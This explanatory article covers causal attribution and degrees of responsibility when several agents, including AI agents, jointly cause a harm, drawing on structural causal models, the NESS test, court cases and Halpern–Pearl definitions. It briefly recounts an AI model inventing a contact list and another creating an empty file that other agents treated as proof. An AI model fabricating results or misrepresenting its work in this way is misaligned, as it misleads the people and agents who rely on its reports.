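# Causal Attribution and Degrees of Responsibility When Many Agents Cause a Harm

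## What has to be decided when many agents cause one harm?

Causal attribution means tracing a particular outcome back to the actions that caused it. Courts do it when several people have contributed to an injury, and engineers do it after an accident. Philosophers and computer scientists have spent some fifty years trying to define the relation both look for, called actual causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, says that it relates particular events, that it depends on what actually happened, that people usually assert it afterwards, and that it bears on moral responsibility and legal liability. "This command erased that database" is a claim of actual causation, while "smoking causes cancer" states a general tendency.

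A harm is often easy to trace to its cause when only one agent is involved. "Agent" here means a person, an organisation or an AI system whose action may contribute to an outcome. When there are several agents, their contributions can combine or duplicate one another, or one can stop another from taking effect. The people asking who caused the harm also often want different things. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and the machines they command, lists four such people. An operator needs to know what to repair, and an insurer needs to know what the loss should cost. A regulator wants an explanation, and the vendor of a suspected component wants to know whether it was really at fault.

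### The deletion example

A small case shows the difficulty and is simple enough to apply any method to. Agent A controls access to a company's database, and agents B and C can each send a command to delete the data. The data are deleted if A grants access and at least one of B and C sends the command. All three agents act, and the data are deleted.

In a timed variant with the same three actions, B's command arrives first and erases the data. C's command arrives a moment later, when no data is left.

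Both stories leave open whether the agents are people or programs, what they knew, and whether somebody told them to act. Only some of the questions below depend on these details, but those questions depend on them almost entirely.

### Five questions inside one

"Who is responsible for the lost data?" runs together at least five questions.

The narrowest question is whether a given action was a cause at all, and the answer is yes or no. How much the action mattered is a further question. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the difference with two elections, one won by 6 votes to 5 and the other by 11 to 0. Any one of the winner's six supporters could have reversed the close result by switching sides, but nobody could have reversed the landslide alone. Halpern wants to count every supporter as a cause in both elections and still give each of the eleven less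 responsibility than each of the six. A yes-or-no notion of causation cannot express that difference in degree. The deletion example is uneven in the same way, because C duplicated what B did and nobody duplicated what A did.

Blame depends on what an agent knew, or ought to have known, before acting. Halpern imagines a firing squad of ten marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, none of whom knows which rifle is loaded. Only one marksman caused the death, but all ten fired with the same knowledge, so there is reason to blame them equally. A doctor whose drug kills a patient certainly caused the death, but may have had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Ability matters too. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) frames the problem as fair attribution among agents that jointly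 cause an outcome, given what each could do. If B could have warned the others and C could not, the two may deserve different treatment even though they sent the same command.

The next decision is who pays, and how much. Suppose the lost data cost $90,000 to reconstruct. An insurer needs amounts that add up to $90,000, and a measure of how much each action mattered may not provide them. In the 6–5 election, each of the six voters in the majority mattered fully, so their scores can't sensibly be used as shares of a total. Du and Chen give this warning about their own scores, which they describe as degrees of responsibility for an outcome, not shares of it.

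Repair is different again, since the best thing to change may be something that took no action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's model o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days. One fix the report discusses is to change the workspace, rather than either agent, by tagging each shared file with its origin. Other agents could then have seen that Sonnet had just created the file, not found it. In the deletion example, the fix might be a backup or a confirmation step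 before any bulk deletion.

Two further distinctions keep these questions separate. Du and Chen borrow the four headings of negligence law (duty, breach, causation and harm) and report on each separately, so their verdict can record both that an agent broke a rule and that the breach made no difference to the outcome. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which identifies the agent whose action led to the outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation that authorised it. An investigator may establish that B sent the command without knowing who answers for B, for instance because B used an account that several departments share.

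### Writing the example as a structural causal model

Many formal methods describe how a situation works before identifying causes. The standard description is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. Halpern distinguishes exogenous variables, whose values are set by factors outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values are set by the equations. Only endogenous variables can count as causes or effects. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the other variables.

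For the deletion example let A, B, C and D be endogenous, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A stands for A granting access, B and C for the two delete commands, and D for the loss of the data. Three exogenous variables, UA, UB and UC, stand for whatever led each agent to act or to hold back. The equations are:

- A = UA
- B = UB
- C = UC
- D = A and (B or C)

With ones and zeros, "or" takes the larger value and "and" takes the smaller, so we can also write the last line as D = min(A, max(B, C)). When everyone acts, the context is UA = UB = UC = 1, so A = B = C = 1. Then max(B, C) = 1 and D = min(1, 1) = 1, which means the data are gone.

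The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side fixes the left and never the reverse. This matters once one asks what would have happened otherwise. To answer, the analyst makes an intervention: strike out the equation for one variable, write in a chosen value, and leave every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that overrides the usual causes of one variable without interfering with the rest of the system. Suppose B had sent nothing. The model becomes:

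- A = 1
- B = 0, in place of B = UB
- C = 1
- D = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1

In this model, removing only B's command does not save the data. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under an intervention, and the counterfactual "if B had not sent its command, the data would have survived" is false here. Courts use the but-for test to ask the same question, whether the harm would have happened without the act.

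Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Suppose an engineer had locked the storage so that no command could take effect. This intervention sets D to 0 but leaves A, B and C at 1, because the agents would still have acted. If a log showed that B and C always act together, seeing that C did not act would be evidence that B did not act either, but stopping C by intervention would give no evidence about B.

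Someone has to choose the model's variables, and that choice limits which causes the analysis can find. Halpern points out that no one can conclude that smoking caused a man's lung cancer from a model with no variable for smoking. The model above includes neither a backup nor whoever wrote the access policy, so neither can be identified as a cause. An analyst could even treat A's grant of access as a fixed background condition, as people treat oxygen in a forest fire, which would rule A out as a cause before the analysis began.

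Halpern counts this dependence on the model as a virtue because he thinks the dispute should be about which model better represents the world. Hitchcock calls it a recurring problem. He requires, at minimum, that a model yield the events that actually happened and that the counterfactuals that follow from it be true. These conditions rule out plainly bad models, but people can still disagree widely about which of the others to use, and when money is at stake, each party has an interest in which variables are included.

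### Overdetermination and preemption

The timed variant shows how much room Hitchcock's two conditions leave in choosing a model. Whether or not B's command arrives first, the data disappear if and only if A grants access and B or C sends a command. The equation D = A and (B or C) is therefore true of both stories, and the four-variable model meets the two conditions in both. But B and C are interchangeable in that model, so no definition of cause that uses only the model can treat them differently. Anyone who thinks the order of the commands matters has to represent it in the variables.

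Halpern considers one shortcut for a parallel case, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The shortcut gives the outcome three values: intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, shattered by Billy's. He says it borders on cheating, since the modeller has then written the answer into the question. The better course is to add variables for the intermediate events. Let EB be 1 if B's command erases the data, and EC be 1 if C's does:

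- EB = A and B
- EC = A and C and not EB
- D = EB or EC

The third condition in the line for EC represents the timing, since C's command can erase the data only if B's has not already done so. The table gives the values in the actual run and after the same intervention on B as before.

| | A | B | C | EB | EC | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

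If B is removed, the data is still erased, but by C's command, which did nothing in the actual run.

The original story is a case of overdetermination, in which several actions each suffice for the outcome, or more agents act than the outcome needed. B's command suffices given that A has granted access. The 11–0 election is an example of the second kind, with five more votes than it needed. The timed variant is a case of preemption, in which one action produces the outcome before a second action, which would also have produced it, can take effect.

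Preemption can be early or late. If C's program were designed to send no command once it detected B's, C's contribution would never begin, and philosophers would call this early preemption. In the timed variant, C's command is already on its way when the data disappear, so the preemption is late. Late preemption has been harder for theories of causation to handle.

Opinions differ on how much weight to put on overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set off much of the modern debate, thought such cases unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock holds that most people do judge both actions to be causes. An insurer handling a claim cannot set such a case aside, and may not know which kind of case it is. Telling the deletion example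 from its timed variant depends on two timestamps, and Du and Chen complain that the logs now available, which were built for debugging, do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came, or whether any are missing.

### Why AI agents produce so many of these cases

Lewis also believed that causes seldom overdetermine their effects. In the standard example, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. People rarely act with such exact timing, but software can easily do so.

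One reason is that the agents may be copies of one model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this as the status quo, because varying the models costs money and loses the convenience of a standard. A single odd input can then make all the agents fail at once. If B and C are copies and both read the same misleading maintenance ticket, the second delete command is hardly a coincidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures this effect on forecasting questions and finds that errors correlated at 0.68 between agents running the same model and at 0.40 between agents running different ones. Ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, against 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The gap is within the margin of error,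 but there is no sign that the other nine agents helped.

Buying from several vendors helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture, which gives little reason to expect models' errors to become less alike as the models improve. The study measured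 shared mistakes on exam questions, not shared actions such as delete commands.

Redundant checks can be a second source of overdetermination, depending on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose three agents review a deletion. If any one of them can veto it, the deletion goes through only when all three miss the problem, so each miss was necessary. If the majority decides and all three approve, two approvals were enough, and the deletion would have gone through even if any one reviewer had objected. Majority voting therefore produces overdetermination whenever all the reviewers make the same mistake, which copies of the same agent are prone to do. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in models that grade other models, which mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*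 (2026) applies this to safety designs that layer several checks and rely on them failing under different conditions. Standby agents, which take over when a first agent stalls, lead to preemption instead.

The third source is delegation. Reid and colleagues observe that an agent that receives a request tends to assume that somebody has approved it. Security engineers call an agent with permission that acts on behalf of one without it a "confused deputy", and A could easily have granted access this way. A planning agent P that gives one job to both B and C adds the equations B = P and C = P to the model. Removing B's command alone still changes nothing, but setting P to 0 removes both commands. If a planner gets no reply from B within its time limit and passes the job to C, it creates the timed variant without anyone intending it.

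Two instructions can also call for the same act when only one of them causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same time. The soldiers obey the higher rank, so they advance on the major's order. An agent that receives the same delete instruction from its planner and from a peer may be in the soldiers' position, and a log showing that both messages arrived would not be enough to tell which one it followed.

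## Which counterfactual tests do courts use, and where do they fail?

Courts start from the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. In the deletion example, removing B's or C's command alone does not save the data, so neither passes the test. A passes, because setting A to 0 gives D = min(0, max(1, 1)) = 0 and the data survive. B and C would each argue in defence that the other would have deleted the data anyway. A court that relied on this test alone would find that the agent who granted access caused the loss and that the two who sent delete commands did not.

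The but-for test is only the first of two stages. Once a court has found a cause in fact, it asks whether that cause was also a legal or "proximate" cause, meaning one connected closely enough with the harm to justify liability. The second stage is needed because too many things pass the first. When a ship sinks with its cargo, both the decision to build the ship and the buyer's decision to order the cargo pass the but-for test. The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) gives this example and treats such false positives as the test's main inadequacy. When several agents act, the more serious error is that a real cause can fail the test.

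### A drug death with several drugs

In the US Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a twenty-year prison sentence depended on which test of causation applied. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who had already injected oxycodone that day and died the next morning. Federal law sets a twenty-year minimum sentence for a dealer when death "results from" use of the drug. A toxicologist found traces of heroin and several other drugs in Banka's body and called the heroin a contributing factor. Neither he nor a medical examiner could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though she thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

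The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia's opinion gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which he took to be but-for causation. In his baseball example, the visitors' first batter hits a home run, and the victory results from it if they win 1–0, but nobody would say so if they win 5–2. A small contribution can still count if it tips the balance, as when poison kills a man already weakened by disease. The government wanted a looser test, under which it would be enough for the heroin to contribute to a combined force that was itself a but-for cause of death. It pointed out that at least 46 per cent of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. Scalia objected that nobody could say how large the contribution had to be, for instance whether it was enough to make death 50, 15 or 5 per cent more likely.

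The ruling covers only cases where the drug was not enough to kill by itself, and that limit matters for B and C. Courts generally convict both attackers when two people, acting separately, inflict fatal wounds at the same moment. The Court neither accepted nor rejected this exception to the but-for test, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. Once A has granted access, B's command is enough to erase the data, so B is more like one of the two attackers than like Burrage.

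Some lawyers try to repair the but-for test by describing the harm more narrowly. In the timed variant, the loss at the exact second B's command arrived would not have happened without B. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this assumes the answer, because the lawyer picks the details that make the favoured cause necessary. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes a cause of the injury. Another repair is to remove B's and C's commands together. The data then survives, but it also survives in the timed variant, where C's command did nothing, so this repair does not distinguish a duplicate cause from an act that came too late.

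### The NESS test

Richard Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The action has to be necessary only to that set, so it still counts as a cause when a second sufficient set is present at the same time. The test builds on John Stuart Mill's 1843 argument that an effect follows from a group of conditions that together suffice for it, although people usually name only one or two of them. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought this idea into legal theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright developed it in a series of articles from 1985 onwards.

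Applying the test to the deletion example means listing the sets of actions that actually occurred and checking whether each set guarantees the loss, whatever the agents outside it do.

| Set | Does it guarantee the loss? | Elements it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | No, since nobody may send a command | – |
| {B}, {C} or {B, C} | No, since A may refuse access | – |
| {A, B} | Yes | A and B |
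| {A, C} | Yes | A and C |
| {A, B, C} | Yes | A only |

The two minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, meaning that neither would suffice if it lost an element. A and B are causes because each is necessary to {A, B}. A's grant of access erases nothing without B's command, and the command has no effect without the grant. C is a cause for the same reason as a member of {A, C}, so all three agents are causes.

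The last row shows why the but-for test gave a different answer. In this model, the test amounts to checking which elements are necessary within the full set of actions, where B and C make each other redundant. Wright and Puppe therefore treat the but-for test as a corollary of NESS that works only when nothing overdetermines the outcome.

### What makes a set sufficient?

The table was easy to fill in because the equations specify which conditions guarantee which outcomes. Wright's early articles had no equations, and critics have concentrated on the word "sufficient". Halpern considers a case Wright had discussed, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set for her death, and the poisoning is necessary to that set, so Claire's act also seems to pass the test,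 even though it did not kill Pamela.

Wright answered that the set is incomplete unless it includes the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replied that the set guarantees her death without that condition, because when the poison takes effect, either she is alive and it kills her, or she is already dead. He also asked where the list of conditions would stop, since one could also require that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

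Wright later relied on a distinction between lawful and causal sufficiency. Conditions are *lawfully* sufficient if the outcome is bound to follow from them under the laws of nature. They are *causally* sufficient only if they meet every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. In Wright and Puppe's example, a victim drinks a lethal poison with no antidote and is beheaded with an axe while the poison is still spreading. The poison is lawfully sufficient because it guarantees her death within hours. But some of the conditions for death by poisoning are never met, while all the conditions for death by bleeding are, so only the axe belongs to a causally sufficient set.

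This handles preemption, but Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, think it may be circular. They agree that lawful sufficiency is too weak. For example, one can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the height. If Wright requires causal sufficiency instead, he is explaining causation with a concept that already includes it. They add that NESS assumes determinism, because conditions that make an outcome only probable are not sufficient for it.

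The circle is a serious problem for anyone who wants NESS to say what causation is. It matters less to an investigator who already has a structural causal model, because the equations supply the general causal knowledge and leave open only which particular events were causes. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, builds on this by treating each equation as a combination of Wright's causal laws. His version has three steps:

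- A set of events is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation yields it whatever values the other variables take.
- An event is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual events that would not be sufficient without it.
- An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome.

In the timed variant, the chain requirement rules out C. The variables EB and EC record whose command erased the data, and in the actual run EB was 1 and EC was 0. EB = 1 suffices for the loss, so it is a direct NESS cause of the loss. A's grant and B's command are both needed, and together suffice, for EB = 1, so a chain runs from each of them to the loss and both are causes. C is not a cause because its command could lead to the loss only through EC, which stayed at 0. In the four-variable model, which lacks EB and EC, C passes the test, as it did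 in the table.

Beckers finds faults in three earlier attempts to formalise NESS, including one by Baldwin and Neufeld in 2004 that gives different verdicts for two logically equivalent forms of the same equation.

His own formal version also has a flaw, which appears when an agent does nothing. Suppose B had sent no command and C's command had erased the data. B's silence is a direct NESS cause of EB = 0, which is a direct NESS cause of EC = 1, because C's command succeeds only if B's has not. EC = 1 then erases the data, so B's silence counts as a cause of a loss that B had no part in. Beckers calls the same result unacceptable in the story of Suzy and Billy, where Suzy's not throwing her rock would count as a cause of the bottle's shattering.

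Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a stricter definition, in which an action is a cause only if some alternative action would not also have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. Under this definition, B's silence is not a cause of the loss, but neither is what B did in the actual run, because B's silence would have led to the same loss through C.

Beckers's solution, *Counterfactual NESS*, compares the paths by which an action and its alternatives lead to the harm. An action is a cause if it is a NESS cause along some path of variables and some alternative action would not be a NESS cause along that path or any part of it. B's command leads to the loss through EB. Silence would have led to the loss through EB and EC, a longer path, so the command made a difference to how the data were lost and is a cause. If B is silent, the silence leads to the loss through EB and EC. Sending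 the command would have led to the loss through EB alone, which is part of that path, so the silence is not a cause.

All three agents pass Counterfactual NESS in the original deletion example, and A and B pass it in the timed variant. Every but-for cause also passes, so the test only adds to the causes that the but-for test identifies. The Halpern–Pearl definitions instead require that the but-for test succeed under some setting of the other variables.

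### Twenty people and a bus

Judges have usually dealt with overdetermination without equations, and less systematically. An influential source in the United States is the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law of civil wrongs. Its first two editions described a cause as a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase that Wright and Puppe criticise for mixing causation with a judgement about responsibility. The third edition separates "factual causation" from "scope of liability". Under its section 27, on multiple sufficient causes, a court sets the competing act aside and then applies the but-for test. If C's command is set aside, the data would have survived without B's command, so B is a factual cause. By the same reasoning, so is C. Wright and Puppe object that a court can apply this test correctly only if it already knows whether the competing acts worked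 together or one forestalled the other.

The US Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) describes a comment to section 27 that goes further. In its example, three people lean on a car at the same moment and it rolls off a cliff. Each pushed too weakly to move it alone, but any two would have been enough. The comment counts each person as a factual cause, although no one's push was necessary or sufficient. Three reviewers who all approve a deletion that needs only two votes are in the same position.

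The British case involved far more contributors. In March 2020 the government closed businesses across the country because of Covid-19. Many were insured against interruption following a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, brought a test case against eight insurers. The insurers relied on the but-for test, arguing that without the cases inside any one 25-mile circle, the government would have acted in the same way because of the cases elsewhere. The judges agreed that it probably would have. But about twenty such circles cover England, and the same argument applies to each, which would mean that no cases anywhere caused the closures.

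The UK Supreme Court compared the outbreak to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. Under the but-for test, no individual push caused the bus's destruction, because the other nineteen people would still have pushed it over. NESS avoids this result. If the pushers are equally strong and fourteen are just enough, any fourteen of them form a minimal sufficient set, and each person belongs to 27,132 of the 38,760 possible sets. According to Wright's *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, the example is adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who until recently agreed that courts need NESS for such cases.

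The judges instead based their decision on the insurance contracts. Both parties to such a contract would have known that epidemics spread across any geographic boundary, so they could not reasonably have meant cases outside the circle to cancel the cover for cases inside it. An insurer that wanted that exclusion should have written it into the policy.

If each infection in a national epidemic can be a cause, it is hard to see which contribution would be too small. Wright's pollution case shows how easily a contributor counts as a cause under NESS. One firm discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The second firm's 13 units and one of the first firm's make 14, so the second firm is a cause. By the same reasoning, a third firm that released a single unit would also be a cause, since its unit and 13 of the first firm's make 14. Halpern points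 out that this result depends on the model. If the first firm can discharge only 15 units or none, the second firm's effluent is never needed.

Wright accepts that even a trivial contribution counts as a cause. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, he considers a teaspoon of water added to a flooding river. If a million people had made the same flood with a teaspoonful each, and no teaspoonful contributed, the destruction would be "an unexplained, non-caused miracle". He says the person who adds a teaspoonful to the flooding river should escape liability for reasons of responsibility, not causation. The Restatement similarly excuses someone whose contribution to the harm "pales by comparison" with the others.

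The UK judges doubted that causation is purely a question of fact. In their view, whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on the context, and in an insurance claim that context is what the insurer agreed to cover. Wright's view has a practical advantage when several bodies investigate the same incident. A regulator and an insurer could agree on who caused the data loss while disagreeing about who should answer for it.

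### From cause to share

Even when the causes of a harm are agreed, how much each defendant owes can remain unsettled. In *Paroline*, a woman called Amy in the court papers sought restitution for the continuing trade in images of her abuse as a child. Thousands of people had possessed the images, and Doyle Paroline had two of them. She asked him for nearly $3.4 million in lost income and treatment costs, under a law that orders offenders to pay the "full amount of the victim's losses". She did not know who Paroline was, and nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller if one fewer person had possessed the images. The trial court applied the but-for test and awarded her nothing, but the appeals court held him liable for the full amount.

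The US Supreme Court rejected both results. Justice Kennedy wrote that the looser causal tests are "a kind of legal fiction" because conduct that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome cannot strictly have caused it. The British judges later took the opposite view of the bus. Kennedy still thought it would be nonsensical to deny people redress because many wrongdoers had harmed them instead of one. He told trial courts to set an amount that fits the defendant's "relative role in the causal process". They could consider how many offenders there were, how many had been or were likely to be convicted, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had shared any or helped to produce them.

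Kennedy offers these factors as guideposts and gives no formula for weighing them. Suppose 10,000 people possessed the images and courts would eventually convict 1,000 of them. Splitting the $3.4 million equally among all the possessors comes to $340 each, and splitting it among those convicted comes to $3,400 each. Both counts are on Kennedy's list of factors.

One dissent concluded that the law as written made it impossible to determine Paroline's part of the loss, and that "arbitrary is not good enough for the criminal law" (quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2014). Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have allowed an award of the full amount. This avoids calculating a share, but it is unfair to whichever defendant pays first unless he can recover from the others, and the majority found no clear legal basis for such a claim.

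The same difficulty arises in the deletion example, which has only three agents. A, B and C all pass the NESS test for the $90,000 loss. An equal split would charge each of them $30,000. Charging A half would reflect that nobody duplicated A's action. Holding each liable for the whole sum, with a right to recover from the others, would protect the company if one of them could not pay. NESS gives no reason to prefer any of these, because it only identifies each of the three as a cause.

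## How do structural equations identify an actual cause?

The NESS test replaces the but-for question with one about sufficient sets. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but applied it under changed circumstances. *Causes and Explanations* starts with two fires advancing on a house. The early fire burns it down, and the late fire would have done so soon afterwards, so the early fire fails the but-for test. But if firefighters had reached the house between the two arrivals, it would have survived without the early fire. Halpern and Pearl call such a supposition a contingency, and count an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it under a suitable contingency.

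The hard part is specifying which contingencies are suitable. If nobody had started the early fire, whether the house burned would have depended on the late one, which in fact burned nothing. Informally, Halpern and Pearl allow only contingencies that leave the actual causal process undisturbed. They made this condition precise in 2001 and corrected it in 2005. Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

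### The three conditions

Each version has three conditions, AC1, AC2 and AC3, and the versions differ only in AC2. Let X be the candidate cause, which may be one or more variables, let x be its actual value, and let φ be the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u. Square brackets mark an intervention, so [X ← x′]¬φ means that φ would not occur if X were set to x′.

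- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. A cause contains nothing idle. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

In the 2001 version, AC2 has two parts. The analyst divides the endogenous variables into Z, which includes X and roughly covers the path from cause to outcome, and W, which contains the rest.

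- AC2(a): for some division into Z and W and some values x′ and w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Under the contingency W = w, changing X prevents the outcome.
- AC2(b): for every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, where z stands for actual values. Under the same contingency, the outcome occurs if X keeps its actual value, even if one also holds any of the Z variables at the values they actually had.

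AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) is there to rule out events like the late fire.

The 2005 version keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other part.

- AC2(bᵘ): for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ. The outcome must still occur if one carries out only part of the contingency and lets the other W variables follow their equations.

The 2015 version replaces all of this with one condition.

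- AC2(aᵐ): for some set W of variables with actual values w, and some x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing X prevents the outcome when one freezes the variables in W at the values they actually had.

This version needs no counterpart to AC2(b), because returning X to its actual value while the frozen variables keep theirs reproduces what actually happened, including the outcome.

A witness is the combination (W, w, x′) that makes AC2 true. It specifies which variables to hold fixed, at what values, and what to change X to. For a but-for cause, W is empty because no contingency is needed. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. He knows of no convincing way to prove any version right, and thinks the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

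### Suzy and Billy

In the standard test case, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock alone would have shattered it, but Suzy's gets there first. A naive model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for whether the bottle shatters, BS, with the equation BS = ST or BT.

In this model, both throws are causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks if and only if Suzy throws, and the same holds with the names exchanged. The 2015 version does not permit that contingency, because Billy did throw. With BT held at 1, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does, so neither throw is a cause alone, though the two together are. No version singles out Suzy's throw, because the model does not distinguish it from Billy's.

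The better model adds SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The table gives the actual values and the results of the tests that matter.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy, AC2(a): ST ← 0, BT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy, AC2(b): ST ← 1, BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
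| Billy, AC2(a): BT ← 0, ST ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, AC2(b): BT ← 1, ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy, AC2(aᵐ): ST ← 0, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy, AC2(aᵐ): BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw counts as a cause under every version of the definition. Billy's throw satisfies AC2(a) but fails AC2(b), which requires the bottle to break even when BH is held at its actual value of 0. Billy's rock never hit, and with BH fixed at 0, his throw cannot break the bottle without Suzy's. His throw also fails under the 2015 version, by a shorter argument. Suzy's rock hits whatever Billy does, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that.

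Halpern chose the rule about actual values because of how people argue about such cases. Someone who blames Suzy and not Billy points out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The rule tests this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, removing Suzy's throw, and checking whether the bottle survives. The resulting scenario is odd because Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, yet his rock still does not hit. It serves to isolate the causal path from Suzy's throw by blocking the path from Billy's, not to predict what would have happened without her. Some later refinements discount scenarios that are too abnormal.

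### Why the 2001 version had to change

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the flaw in the 2001 version with a story about a prisoner. For this story only, let A = 1 if one man loads a second man's gun, B = 1 if the second man shoots, C = 1 if a third man loads and shoots his own gun, and D = 1 if the prisoner dies, so D = (A and B) or C. The first man loads the second man's gun, the second does not shoot, and the third loads and shoots his own, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

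The 2001 version wrongly counts loading a gun as a cause of the prisoner's death even though nobody fired that gun. Under the contingency B = 1 and C = 0, the second man shoots and the third does not. The prisoner then dies if A = 1 and lives if A = 0, so AC2(a) and AC2(b) both hold. They hold only because the contingency includes a shot that the second man never fired.

AC2(bᵘ) blocks this by requiring that the prisoner still die when only part of the contingency is carried out. If C is set to 0 and B stays at its actual value of 0, then D = (1 and 0) or 0 = 0, and the prisoner lives. No other contingency would make loading the gun a cause, because loading matters only when B = 1 and C = 0. The 2015 version does not allow B = 1, since the second man did not shoot.

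The same pattern could easily occur among software agents. One agent passes a password to a second, which never uses it, while a third deletes the data with its own credentials. An auditor who applied the 2001 version would list the unused password as a cause of the deletion. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues report in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that the 2005 correction also gives more intuitive results when engineers use the definition to find which part of a program made it violate its specification.

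### Causes and parts of causes

A forest fire example shows what the 2015 version loses and gains. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). In the conjunctive case, the fire requires both the lightning and the match, so FF = L ∧ MD. In the disjunctive case, either is enough, so FF = L ∨ MD.

In the conjunctive case, each event passes the but-for test, and all three versions count each as a cause. In the disjunctive case, the 2001 and 2005 versions still count each event as a cause, because the fire depends on it under the contingency that the other did not occur. The 2015 version does not allow that contingency. Changing L or MD alone leaves the fire burning, but changing both prevents it. The cause is therefore the pair, L = 1 and MD = 1, and each event is *part of a cause*.

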